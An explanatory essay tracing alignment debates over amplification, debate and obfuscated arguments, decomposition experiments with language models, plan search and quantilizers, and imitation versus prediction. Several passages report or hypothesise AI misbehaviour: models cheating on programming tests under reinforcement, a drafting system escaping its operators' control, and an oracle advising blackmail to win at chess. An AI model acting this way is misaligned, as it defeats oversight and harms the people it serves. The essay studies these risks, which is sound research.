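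A commenter had warned Christiano in the spring of 2018 that newcomers would need time to catch up. Christiano answered that nobody has to absorb everything. The relay didn't test that answer, because its players worked one after another and each inherited all the earlier work.

In 2019 Ought switched to dividing questions into a tree of sub-questions. It built software called Mosaic, in which each user saw only one sub-question. It also studied whether people could divide up the work of judging an answer. Its January 2020 report on this covered arguments about film reviews, a very different task from inventing new mathematics. By September 2022 Ought was publishing tools for programs that combine many calls to a language model.

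### Wentworth's objection from ordinary workplaces

In 2022 John Wentworth cited the relay in a broad attack on schemes that divide up thinking. He called the piece a rant and said his considered view was kinder. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, that progress rarely accumulated, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

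Wentworth thought anybody who had worked at a company with more than a dozen employees could have predicted this. He pictured amplification as an infinite bureaucracy, in which people with little time delegate to others with little time. Its defenders reply that everyone in it is trying to help, but Wentworth said the same is true of most real bureaucrats. In his view, organizations fail mainly because it is hard to coordinate people and to decide exactly what one person should hand to another. He agreed that some work divides well, such as making cars on a production line. But a general method of alignment would have to divide nearly every problem it was used on, and a single problem that didn't divide could ruin the result.

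Wentworth made the same prediction about "sandwiching", a kind of experiment proposed by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which people without expert knowledge try to get expert-quality work from a model that has the knowledge. He compared this to a business owner who knows what the business needs writing a contract with a lawyer who knows the law. He expected an owner who was also a lawyer to write a much better contract than the two could together. If firms had a good general way around this, he argued, they would already be using it. One reader replied that sandwiching is a way of scoring any method of supervision, including methods that don't divide the work.

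Wei Dai was sceptical of amplification, but he didn't think ordinary companies were good evidence against it. Economists explain most of the waste in organizations by their members' different interests. Copies of one helpful person would have the same interests, and the scheme would supply as much of their labour as anyone wanted. Dai asked why those two advantages wouldn't be enough.

Wentworth answered that people who share a goal still have to find out what is worth doing, and that prices help them do this. Another commenter supported him with a story from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates had spent hours every week negotiating rules about meeting friends and ordering food. They then agreed to each estimate the infection risk they had taken and pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. From the price, each person could see how much a risk mattered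 to the rest of the house. The payments weren't meant to prevent cheating, because the housemates trusted each other to be honest. This shows that people with shared goals still need to pass information around, but that a simple rule can make this easy.

Wentworth also described how a group of well-meaning workers could go wrong. A worker far down the tree drops the assigned task and replies with a gripping argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. The worker above finds it convincing and passes it on. If one reply in 10,000 were like this, a tree of 111,111 pieces would contain about eleven, and the most gripping would travel furthest whether or not they were true. Christiano had listed ideas that are good at spreading among his worries in 2018. In Wentworth's example, workers select such ideas by using their own judgment, so the group's normal operation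 favors them. Wentworth was more hopeful about a group that could run experiments, which would give it a reason to reject a persuasive falsehood.

Rohin Shah gave the most detailed defence. He had predicted the relay's poor results before anyone played. For a problem that would take one person five hours, he had expected the relay to take more than 50 times as long, or over 250 hours and 1,500 players. He would have been significantly more optimistic with turns of 30 minutes. He also pointed out that a firm has to train every employee in a new procedure, while a developer can train one model and copy it, so the copies could follow much more elaborate procedures than any firm could teach its staff. Wentworth accepted this point, but thought that if the scheme depended on it, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people.

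If each question is split into two sub-questions, a hundred rounds of amplification would imitate a bureaucracy of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers. Shah thought that such a group could use methods that no human organization can. Wentworth replied that organizations seem to get worse as they grow, and he saw no reason to expect the trend to reverse at enormous sizes.

Another reader, an engineer, agreed with Wentworth from experience. He wrote that ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but only if they keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge largely overlaps. A problem with a laser may be easiest to solve by changing an algorithm, and only someone who knows about both will notice. He expected a project to collapse if a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

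One answer to this is that, unlike in a company, the workers in later rounds of Christiano's scheme are much more capable than the first ones. Another commenter argued that it doesn't matter if a group fails at important problems, as long as each model improves on the last. If so, the relay tested only the first round. But every later round depends on the group doing better than its members, and the relay players generally did worse than one player working alone.

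Wentworth says that in the summer of 2019 he asked Christiano what he would do when Ought's experiments failed, and that Christiano said he would go back to more foundational research. Christiano had done so by 2022, but in his published reasons he wrote about knowledge that people can't reach and didn't mention the relay.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Christiano's fallback was that a group might be able to judge an answer piece by piece even if it couldn't find the answer that way. He and Beth Barnes tested a version of this by having people argue for opposite answers to physics questions in front of human judges. In *Debate update* (2020), they reported a problem they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

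Suppose two debaters disagree about whether 8,051 is prime. The honest one says it isn't, using a theorem of Fermat's. By that theorem, if 8,051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by 8,051 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 must have smaller factors. A computer can work this out with about a dozen squarings, but the result doesn't show what the factors are.

The dishonest debater says that 8,051 is prime because no number from 2 to 89 divides it. If that were true, it would prove the claim, since any number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, here about 89.7. The debater splits the argument into two parts, that no number from 2 to 45 divides 8,051 and that no number from 46 to 89 does. Each part is split again until there are 88 claims that anybody can check. Of these, 87 are true, but the claim that 83 doesn't divide 8,051 is false, because 83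 × 97 = 8,051.

The honest debater knows that one of the 88 claims is false but doesn't know which half of the list to attack. A judge who checks 20 claims at random has a 23% chance of finding the false one. With a number this small, someone can check all 88. Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, for which the list would have roughly 10³⁰⁸ entries. A debater who could reliably pick the right half could factor the number, which is far beyond any existing computer.

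The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, which also has many steps. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains a mistake somewhere. Every step in the honest argument is correct, and so is nearly every step in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would cause real trouble, because a judge could learn that the proof of a primality test is short enough for an honest critic to find a mistake in it. They were more worried by their physics questions, such as those about icebergs and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they studied.

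The debater starts with a wrong answer and thinks of a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater asserts that claim in support of the answer, then repeats the process. If the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is 1 in 1,024. On average five are false, which lets the debater prove almost anything. But neither the debater nor the opponent knows which claims are false, so cross-examination doesn't reveal them.

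Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument has to be short or able to survive a few mistakes. If a single error makes a million-step argument fail, a judge has to check 990,000 steps to have a 99% chance of finding it. If the argument fails only when it contains at least a hundred errors, about 46,000 random checks are enough.

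This undermines what Christiano told sceptics in 2018, that someone could challenge an answer by following one doubt down the tree and checking only six of its 111,111 pieces. That works only if the challenger knows which branch to doubt. If one of the 100,000 pieces at the bottom is wrong, a random path has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching it. Barnes and Christiano described the problem as a possible limit on amplification as well as debate. A group can still examine arguments too long for one person, but perhaps not arguments that are long compared with the work that went into training the model.

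They also explained why expert knowledge is hard to check this way. An expert may be right to be 90% sure of something because of long experience, without being able to set out steps that a layperson could verify. This is close to Yudkowsky's point about a Go player's feel for a good position. They thought developers would have to find a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably spot flaws, or find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without dividing it up.

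Theorists have continued to work on the problem. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, it arises because an AI may settle a question in a short calculation whose human-readable version is too long to write out. Debaters then have to use the short version to choose which parts of the long one to show. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, says the dishonest debater's strategy takes little computing, while the honest opponent has to solve a problem to answer it. One proposed form of debate has been proved to avoid obfuscation under certain assumptions. One reader admired the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's mind about whether the problem affects schemes that divide up questions.

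### Language models on long tasks

In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues) reported a system that succeeded where the relay players had failed. It used a language model to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Earlier tests had found that single models usually failed beyond five or six disks.

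Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from OpenAI. Each call received the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. Several calls worked on each move, and the system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. If a call gives the right answer with probability p, the required lead is k votes and the task has s steps, then the chance of finishing without a mistake is

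(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

This assumes that the calls err independently and, as a worst case, that all wrong calls give the same answer. If one call in 1,000 is wrong, the system would make about a thousand mistakes without voting. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, a wrong answer wins about one move in a billion, so the chance of any mistake in the whole task is about 0.1%, and the actual run had none.

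The system also threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these often came from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong. Discarding them helped most with errors that several calls shared. A few moves were much harder than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

The result disproves a simple objection to dividing work into small pieces, that errors must accumulate until a long task fails. But Meyerson and colleagues already knew how to divide the task. They put the strategy in every prompt to test whether models can carry out instructions, separately from whether they can discover how to solve a problem, and said that how to find good divisions was an open question. For an even number of disks, the player only has to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg along and making the one legal move that doesn't involve it. Each call therefore just applied a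 rule it was given. Voting protects against occasional errors in applying the rule, but a mistake in the rule itself would reach every call, and they would all vote for the wrong move.

In several systems from 2026, designers also decided how to divide the task. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (February 2026) attributes its system's perfect score on AndroidWorld, a test of operating a phone, to dividing the work. The system has five main agents with fixed jobs, such as planning and carrying out actions, and no agent has to keep track of the whole history. In *One Step at a Time* (2026), a server outside the model decides the order of the steps and gives the model one at a time. This makes the model's behaviour easier to audit, which amplification also needs, but somebody has to write the procedure first.

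In other tests, a model had to work out how to divide a task, but the researchers already knew the right division. One experiment in *OrchestraBench* (2026) used arithmetic problems of the form (a + b) × (c − d), which divide into three steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the three steps on all 20 problems, but the problems were easy enough that it was right just as often when it answered in one go.

*OrchestraBench* also measured how far an error spreads along a chain of agents. On average, a hidden mistake in meaning spread to about one later stage in a chain of three and nearly five in a chain of seven. An outright tool failure spread to no later stages, presumably because the next agent could see it. The 41 relay players had the same trouble with a bug that looked like ordinary code.

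Whether division helps seems to depend heavily on what one worker has to tell the next. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) examines pairs of agents that work in sequence on tasks a planner has already split in two. In a simulated household, one agent explores and the other picks things up, so the first only needs to pass on facts such as that the egg is on the first countertop. In a shopping task, the first agent summarizes the candidate products with their prices and options, and the second chooses from that summary, which may leave out something that turns out to matter. The relay's ten-page documents had the opposite problem, because they kept nearly everything and nobody had time to read them.

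Dividing a question also can't supply knowledge that none of the workers has. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports this as its main finding, though it also found that division makes models better at admitting that they don't know. Its main tests used divisions that researchers had checked by hand. In a smaller trial, a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the divisions itself, and the results suggest that large models can often do this, while weaker ones are less dependable. The main finding fits Christiano's camera story, in which the assistants fail because they lack what the trained model learned from its videos. Assistants that admit they don't know would still help an overseer, who could then refuse to approve the plan.

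Two systems from 2026 come closer to Yudkowsky's challenge because they decide for themselves how to divide the work. *MARS* (2026) describes an agent that does machine-learning research on competition problems and splits each program into modules. It wrote longer programs, in more files, than a version that didn't split them. But these results only measure size, and a human engineer would recognize the modules it chose, such as one for preparing the data and one for the model's design.

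The other, *QED* (2026), is a group of agents that tries to prove open mathematical statements. In its mode for harder problems, one agent writes a plan that lists the intermediate claims, how they depend on each other, and the newest and hardest step. Other agents try to prove the claims and check the results. If they fail, the system revises the plan or starts a new one. It tries up to three plans, with two versions of each plan and three attempts at each version, for a maximum of 18 attempts.

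Here no one knows beforehand how to divide the problem, so a success would show that a group of models can work out how to divide an unsolved problem. But the planning agent sees the entire problem, and marking the hardest step doesn't make that step smaller. To test Yudkowsky's challenge, researchers would have to give each call only a fragment of a problem, withhold the method, and see whether the group finds it. They would also have to check whether any of the calls could explain what the group had found.

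## 2021 and 2022: Does useful thinking require a search over plans?

Yudkowsky had another objection, which would apply even if workers who each see one small piece of a problem could invent something as hard as Hessian-free optimization. He argued that anything that succeeds at a hard enough task does so by searching over plans, and that a strong search for almost any goal is dangerous, no matter who asked for it.

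Yudkowsky made this case in a series of online conversations that began in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, on a Discord server that MIRI had set up. Ngo agreed that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI looked very hard, but thought people might not have to face the problem in that form. Soares moderated, and the transcripts were published as the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations. Yudkowsky asked readers not to call anything in them his main argument, because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's doubts.

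### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo suggested that people might build an AI that understands the world much better than they do but is far less inclined to act on that understanding. Yudkowsky replied that he thought hard problems all involve searching a set of possible inputs for one whose predicted result scores highly. An engineer designing a bridge, for example, sketches designs, predicts how each would carry the traffic, and keeps the best. Yudkowsky said that learning such problems weren't searches would contradict his whole picture of intelligence.

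He compared an AI that is good only at safe problems to a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Training a system to drive red cars also gives it the ability to drive blue ones, because the two skills are almost the same, though a developer might get it to refuse. As evidence, he pointed out that people can design cars even though no part of the brain evolved for that task.

Rohin Shah later summarized the argument and went through the summary with Yudkowsky. By Shah's account, a plan that greatly changes the world will soon go wrong unless it comes from forecasting what might happen, noticing obstacles and finding ways around them. Developers select systems for doing impressive things, so they will eventually select systems that plan this way. This selection doesn't determine what the plans are for, and most goals are easier to reach with more resources and nobody able to interfere.

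Yudkowsky argued that the danger comes from how the world works rather than from the searcher. He imagined a time machine that outputs whatever will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no wishes, but it could still output instructions for tiny machines that kill the programmers, if that would result in more paperclips.

In January 2022 Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon, retold the argument in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictional dialogue between himself and John Wentworth. Wentworth's character imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most plans near the top involve acquiring resources, and most ways of acquiring resources conflict with what people care about, because human values take a lot of information to specify. Each extra bit halves the share of plans that fit a description,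 so if "without harming anything people value" took 40 bits to specify, only about one plan in a trillion would fit it.

Arnold's character then imagines a careful researcher who asks an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for plans and throws away the bad ones. Wentworth's character thinks such researchers expect half of 100 plans to be reasonable. He thinks nearly all possible plans fail, and nearly all of the ones that work are unfriendly, so the researcher might read plans for a very long time before finding a good one.

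The researcher Alex Turner objected that plans come from a particular system, whose training affects which ones it tends to produce, and not from a list of all possible plans. In amplification, the loop starts with a person, whose proposals are harmless far more often than plans picked at random. The danger then depends on how far the search has to go beyond what a person would propose.

Arnold also reread the 2017 Facebook exchange to see whether Christiano had overlooked the problem. He thought Christiano recognized it but believed a system could help someone "think longer" without passing through the dangerous part of the search. Arnold's only counterargument was that helping a person think longer about anything important already requires finding the helpful plans among all the others.

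Comparing the running costs of a heat pump and a boiler doesn't require a search over plans, because the person knows how to divide the question. Inventing a heat pump that uses half the electricity does, because somebody has to propose designs and reject most of them. If an amplified group succeeds, the search took place inside one of the assistants, in the person's choice of what to try next, or across so many workers that none of them could see it.

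### Best of a thousand, best of a trillion

Suppose that one in a billion (10⁹) of the plans a person might propose is harmful but gets the highest score from whoever judges it. If a group collects N proposals and takes the best, the chance that it takes a harmful one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)ᴺ

For a thousand proposals this is about one in a million. A trillion proposals will contain about a thousand harmful ones, so the group is almost certain to pick one of them.

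Jessica Taylor had worked out a way to limit this effect while she was at MIRI. She called it a quantilizer. Instead of taking the best plan, a quantilizer ranks the plans that some trusted source might propose, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how likely the source was to propose it. Throwing away everything outside the top fraction makes each remaining plan 1/q times as likely as before, and no plan gains more than that. So for any kind of harm,

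expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the source

If q is one in a thousand, the harmful plans in the example have at most a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen. The bound is useful because designers can apply it without defining harm, as long as they believe the source would rarely cause it.

The protection runs out as the task gets harder. If one in a million of a person's proposals would do the job, q can be one in a million, and the chance of harm stays below one in a thousand. If only one in a trillion would do, q has to be about one in a trillion, and the bound becomes a thousand, which doesn't limit a probability. Stopping at the first plan that works has the same problem. In the easier case, the search finds about a thousand good plans for every harmful one, but in the harder case it finds about a thousand harmful plans for every good one. In these terms,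 Yudkowsky claims that any task worth giving to a superhuman AI belongs to the harder case.

Amplification could reach that point without anybody running a large search. If the group picks the best of ten proposals from the current assistant in each round, distillation can train the next assistant to produce plans like the winners. The best of ten plans that were each the best of ten is the best of a hundred. After three rounds, one proposal is as good as the best of a thousand from the original person, and after twelve, the best of a trillion. A real model would learn from a limited number of examples, which might never include a harmful plan, but it could still produce one by generalizing from similar plans.

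The calculation assumes that the judge never improves. Suppose each round's group, having better assistants, also catches nine in ten of the harmful plans that would have fooled the previous group. The search then makes harmful plans ten times as common, but the judging makes them ten times as rare, so their share stays at one in a billion. Christiano took a similar view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022). He accepted that probably no fixed reward is safe for an arbitrarily smart AI to pursue as hard as it can, but he was most hopeful about training in which the reward "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained". Amplification is meant to supply such a reward. Whether judging keeps up with searching in every round is then the same question as whether informed oversight works.

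### Plans that nobody carries out

Ngo proposed building systems that only state plans and leave people to carry them out. Shah thought this might be enough. He argued that for such a plan to cause extinction, it would have to be complicated enough that the people following it didn't notice where it was leading. He thought it reasonably likely that AI could make the world safe before it could write plans that deceptive.

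Yudkowsky answered that leaving a plan for humans to execute makes it no safer if the plan is meant to be powerful enough to save the world. If the plan is too weak for its execution to matter, the AI is "strategically isomorphic to a rock". He complained that optimists avoid this choice by never giving examples. When asked how powerful their AI is, they picture it handing over complete recipes for protein factories that build molecular machines, but when asked how safe it is, they picture it giving a mathematician a hint. If they kept the protein factories in mind, he argued, they would notice that no person could check what megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms would do.

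An amplified group would try to check those instructions in pieces, which brings back the problem Barnes and Christiano had found with long arguments. Its success depends on whether each piece comes with a reason that somebody can test. Engineers can check very large designs this way because other engineers divided them into parts that people can understand, but a search that rewards only results doesn't favor such designs.

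A system could also be dangerous before anyone reads its plan. A system that has to come up with new ideas must choose what to think about, what to look up and which tools to use. These choices are already actions, and a system that is supposed to be drafting a plan could use them to escape its operators' control. Yudkowsky made a similar point to Ngo, saying that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever the comments in its code call the task.

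Ngo also suggested restricting the search itself. A system might plan skilfully but be unable to reason about certain things, or it might aim at properties of the plan, such as deference to a person, instead of outcomes in the world. In Shah's summary, Yudkowsky grants that such minds are possible but expects the restrictions to weaken the planning, so the first very capable AI probably won't have them. Yet Yudkowsky also relied on a restriction. He expected any solution people could actually use to be 98% keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects it didn't need, and 2% letting it think about one dangerous subject without inventing a strategy that kills everyone.

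Dividing a project into small tasks is the same kind of restriction, since a worker who designs one valve has no reason to think about the operators. Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed mainly about how much the restriction reduces capability.

### From chess to the galaxy

Ngo replied to Arnold's post by asking readers to replace "cure cancer" in the argument with other tasks, such as beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, and eventually taking over the galaxy. The argument plainly fails for chess, since chess programs search and are harmless, and Ngo thought it probably fails for the poem and the Riemann hypothesis too. He was willing to suppose that it holds for taking over the galaxy. But the argument has the same structure for every task, so it doesn't show whether it holds for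 curing cancer.

Several commenters said that a task becomes dangerous when it is both difficult and entangled with the outside world. Ngo agreed that this made sense but asked why danger should begin at that level rather than at tasks half or ten times as difficult. Another commenter explained that chess programs are safe because programmers can describe every possible move, which nobody can do for curing cancer.

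One reader defended the argument even for chess. An oracle searching for the surest plan has to account for the chance that the player makes a mistake. It might therefore advise the player to ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went, so that the grandmaster realizes the player knows about his affair and loses on purpose. Ngo accepted that a system that plans this widely would do the task better, but he argued that a system can do the task very well without such planning, so selecting for success doesn't have to produce it.

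Ngo argued that evolution shaped people to survive and compete with each other, and hardly at all to do science, so an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but thought Ngo would overestimate how far an AI's scientific ability could go without the other ability, because Ngo didn't know what the two had in common. Yudkowsky thought a system might prove one theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorizing a great many shallow patterns and searching very widely, but he didn't think helping to solve alignment was a task of that sort.

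When Ngo asked what the abilities had in common, Yudkowsky said he had never had much luck explaining it. Ngo asked whether "consequentialism" was precise enough to support predictions, and requested some that Yudkowsky had made in advance. Ngo compared it with George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which can seem to explain almost anything afterward. Yudkowsky answered that this was like asking Newton to prove the power of calculus by showing some valuable object it had produced. He saw consequentialism as a tool for organizing what people know, closer to probability theory than to a theory of gravity.

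That is a reasonable defence of the idea but a weak defence of the forecast. The idea of plan search doesn't by itself predict how much planning an AI needs before it can cure cancer, just as probability theory doesn't predict how hard a coin is to bend. In 2022, Christiano similarly thought that Yudkowsky's reasoning about the deep nature of consequentialism was too sloppy to support conclusions several steps away, and that his claims were much too confident.

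### Skills learned on small tasks

Earlier that June, Yudkowsky had published a long list of reasons to expect disaster. One was that nobody could train an AI on millions of safe tasks and then trust it to build nanotechnology. Christiano replied that developers were unlikely to build such a system. He expected the first AI systems with a very large impact to learn smaller tasks with shorter feedback loops, and then combine those skills in big collaborative projects. Many people would work on the projects at first, and AI systems would gradually take over more of the work.

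The toy case shows why this could matter. Suppose a project has ten parts, and each needs an idea that turns up once in a thousand proposals. A system that proposes complete plans would need about 10³⁰ of them to get all ten parts right. A team that can test each part separately needs about a thousand proposals per part, or ten thousand in total. If one proposal in a billion is harmful and would fool the judge, the team has about a one in 100,000 chance of encountering one. The team still searches over plans, but testing each part keeps the searches short. A commenter under Arnold's post drew a similar distinction between natural selection, which builds on pieces that have already worked, and an oracle that searches possible plans without trying any.

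This is the best answer to Yudkowsky in the exchange, but it depends on being able to test the parts. Engineers can test a pump on a bench, but testing a tenth of an economic policy wouldn't show whether the whole policy will work. Parts that each pass their tests may also do harm together, and choosing the parts is itself planning.

A reader of his post had two other doubts. First, the people in an organization exchange far less information than the parts of one brain do, so a single large model might outperform a group of smaller ones. Second, a new kind of project would give each part of the system unfamiliar inputs, which might cause unexpected behaviour. The reader thought the second problem was milder, since developers could have the system raise an alarm when an input looked unlike its training data.

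Christiano also didn't expect an AI to hide its abilities until it was ready to act. Training keeps selecting for impressive results, so it selects against systems that hold back. By the time some AI could invent molecular machines, people would already have seen other AIs do slightly less impressive things.

### Can a model copy an engineer without planning?

Imitation seemed to avoid the dispute, because a model that copies an engineer's answers might produce good designs without searching for them. In 2022 Christiano asked Soares which human abilities he thought an AI couldn't imitate until it was smart enough to be dangerous.

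Soares gave two examples. An engineer can look at a hard puzzle and state the solution, and Soares doubted that an AI could copy this before it was close to being a good engineer itself. An experienced programmer can read a lot of buggy code, find a bug that depends on how the whole system behaves, and explain the fix. Soares thought an AI that could do this would be close to doing the core work of programming. He said he would be surprised if the programming assistants of the time improved smoothly until they could build something as complex as Twitter without help.

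Christiano argued that each advance in language models ought to count against this view, because Soares was predicting that powerful systems would make plans whose consequences they couldn't explain, and language models seemed able to explain the consequences of their plans as far as they understood them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, does choose moves it can't explain, so Christiano asked whether Soares would predict that nobody could easily train a version that explained its moves. Soares granted that each day of continued improvement in language models counted slightly against him, but said his view had allowed for that.

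Both men could be right about the engineer. To predict what an engineer will say about a new puzzle, a model probably has to reason about consequences, as Christiano had mostly accepted since before 2018. His hope rested on the difference between a model that plans because it has learned to imitate people who plan and a model that imitates people because it has worked out that doing so serves some aim of its own. He thought existing language models were clearly the first kind, partly because people could get them to solve problems much more easily by having them imitate a person solving one. He asked critics to say when they expected this to change.

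### Agents trained on results

The language models that Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed had learned mainly by predicting text. Yudkowsky suspected that making them larger would not be enough, because their training didn't teach them the deeper patterns of problem-solving. Since late 2024, developers have given language models much more training by reinforcement learning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained this way on problems whose answers a program could check. Without any examples of how to reason, the model began to write longer solutions, try other approaches and revisit its mistakes.

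This supports Yudkowsky on an important point. To get models that could carry out long tasks, developers selected for results, and the result looks a lot like plan search. Developers also moved away from the middle ground Christiano had described in 2022, between copying a person's individual steps and training only on final outcomes. A reward given after several hours of work is a single score for the whole course of action, so the feedback loop is long.

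Other features of these agents fit what Christiano and Shah expected. Shah had predicted that shallow rules of thumb would gradually get less shallow, while he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change when real planning appeared. Agents' progress from short tasks to long ones looks more like Shah's picture. Coding agents now routinely find and fix bugs in large programs, the second of Soares's two examples, though people still generally decide what the agents should build. The agents fix bugs largely by making a small change, running the tests and making another, so real results guide the search. Much of their planning appears as text that an overseer can read, which nobody could have counted on in 2018.

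Anthropic's 2025 experiment on cheating in programming tests comes closest to the toy case. Almost no programmer would have proposed those cheats, but they scored as well as honest solutions, so reinforcement made them increasingly common. The judge was a test program that stayed fixed while the model improved, so this was a stronger search under an unchanged reward, which both Christiano and Yudkowsky expected to go wrong.

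## 2022 to 2026: What language models show about imitation

Developers first train language models to imitate human writing by predicting huge amounts of it, and only later teach them to follow instructions or earn rewards. Language models are the closest existing thing to the copies that amplification needs.

Yudkowsky's June 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster includes an argument about the limits of imitating text. He wrote that words trace only the surface of human thought, and that the rest is never written down, so it can't be put in a dataset. For example, when an engineer writes that a bracket will crack, the sentence doesn't include whatever made the engineer look at the bracket. A model that reliably writes such sentences needs its own way of noticing weak brackets. Yudkowsky thought it hard, and probably impossible, to train a powerful system entirely on human words, unless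 the system became powerful enough to contain minds that work out what people are thinking. He argued that such a system would no longer really be imitating people.

The sub-questions and answers in Christiano's scheme are also text. If a new assistant can learn the person's way of thinking from them, it may think roughly as the person does. Otherwise, it has to reach the same answers by a method nobody has examined.

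### Predicting a writer and being one

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky 2023) argues that predicting human text is a different task from imitating the people who wrote it, so training on that text needn't limit a model to their intelligence. Many people at the time believed that it did. A language model's loss on each word is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is zero if the model was certain of that word, and about 6.9 if it gave the word a chance of one in 1,000. Because the model is scored on the word the writer chose, it gets no credit for predicting a different word that would have been just as natural.

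Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the line for 8,633 multiplied 89 by 97. A model predicting the line gets 8,633 first and has to factor it. If the primes were hundreds of digits long, the writer could still multiply them easily, but no existing computer could factor the product.

A page that puts the hash of each text before the text poses the same problem. The writer can make up any text and calculate its hash, but a model predicting the page has to work backwards from the hash to the text. Yudkowsky contrasted this with a generative adversarial network, which only has to invent a pair that looks genuine and can start with the text, as the writer did. Christiano disagreed with the contrast because he thought it was even harder to continue a given text so convincingly that a judge takes the result for human writing.

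Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. A model predicting the results section of a scientific paper has to predict what the experiment found, which the researchers themselves may not have been able to do. Someone may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per word. People also make mistakes, and as he had argued in 2018, an imitator has to know which ones. An actress playing a forgetful man has to know what he would forget, even if her own memory is excellent.

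In the example Yudkowsky thought might be simplest, a person who is asked for random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo," which anyone could do. A mind that heard the first three words, perhaps after reading everything the speaker had ever posted, and gave "mongo" a 20% chance of coming next could play the speaker very well, but it would be far more intelligent than the speaker. Yudkowsky didn't claim that any model had reached this level. He concluded that predicting what people say is harder than being a person, so it would be surprising if models came to think as people do in order to predict them.

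### Christiano's distinction

Christiano agreed with much of this in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. He thought people should see GPT as a predictor, expect it to think very differently from humans, and expect it to become much smarter than humans in the limit. But he thought the training task left open whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or does that thinking by predicting what a person would say.

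He proposed a test in which a model first predicts how a news story will end, then predicts what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the ending. If the model gets 60 stories in 100 right when it answers directly and 75 when it writes out the person's reasoning, the extra 15 come from steps that people invented and the model copied. Those steps work for the model for the same reasons they work for people.

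Christiano thought that answering directly and copying human steps each had advantages. A model has absorbed a lot about news stories that no person knows, which helps it answer directly. But he thought copying human steps was generally the most useful way to apply models to economically valuable work. Although he accepted that this would stop being true in the limit, he expected AI to transform the world well before then, so he considered the question empirical.

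The test is flawed because writing out the steps also gives the model more computation before it answers. Researchers could check for this by replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length. Any improvement that remained would come from the extra computation, and the rest of the original gain would come from the content of the steps.

The distinction matters for amplification. If models get their ability mainly by copying human steps, an overseer can read the steps, question them and hand them to other workers, but if the ability comes from computation that happens before the model writes, the overseer sees only the results.

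Christiano also disputed that much can be inferred about the models from the difficulty of their training task. He imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is in some sense much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a player who ignores the message and moves at random still wins a third of the time, and the difficulty of perfect play is no reason to be impressed by that player. He thought GPT-4's actual score on its task was probably much easier to reach than a human's score on the task of being human.

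### Where a limited predictor spends its effort

Jan Kulveit, another commenter, thought the argument about the limit was correct but the conclusion about human thinking didn't follow. Brains also learn partly by predicting sensory input, and without limits on computation that task is as open-ended as predicting the Internet. For example, a friend of Kulveit's helped analyse the collisions that revealed the Higgs boson, and predicting what the friend would see on the screen would have required a good deal of particle physics. In his view, people and GPTs differ in which data they predict, how they are built, and what limits they work under.

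Those limits force a predictor to use its resources sparingly. Kulveit divided a person's errors into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that caused it, which pushes the model towards thinking as the person does. Random errors, which he thought included "mongo", are more like lottery numbers, and a model with limited resources wouldn't try to predict them.

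A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the hashed texts are strings of ten random letters. There are 26¹⁰, or about 140 trillion, such strings, so a model that can't reverse the hash has a loss of about 32.6 on each. If one pair of a hash and its text appears in every ten million words of training text, learning to reverse the hash would lower the average loss by about 0.000003 per word. Raising the probability of every actual next word by 1% would lower the average loss by about 0.01 per word, roughly 3,000 times as much. Gradient descent can therefore lower the loss far more by improving predictions of ordinary language than by learning the feats in Yudkowsky's examples.

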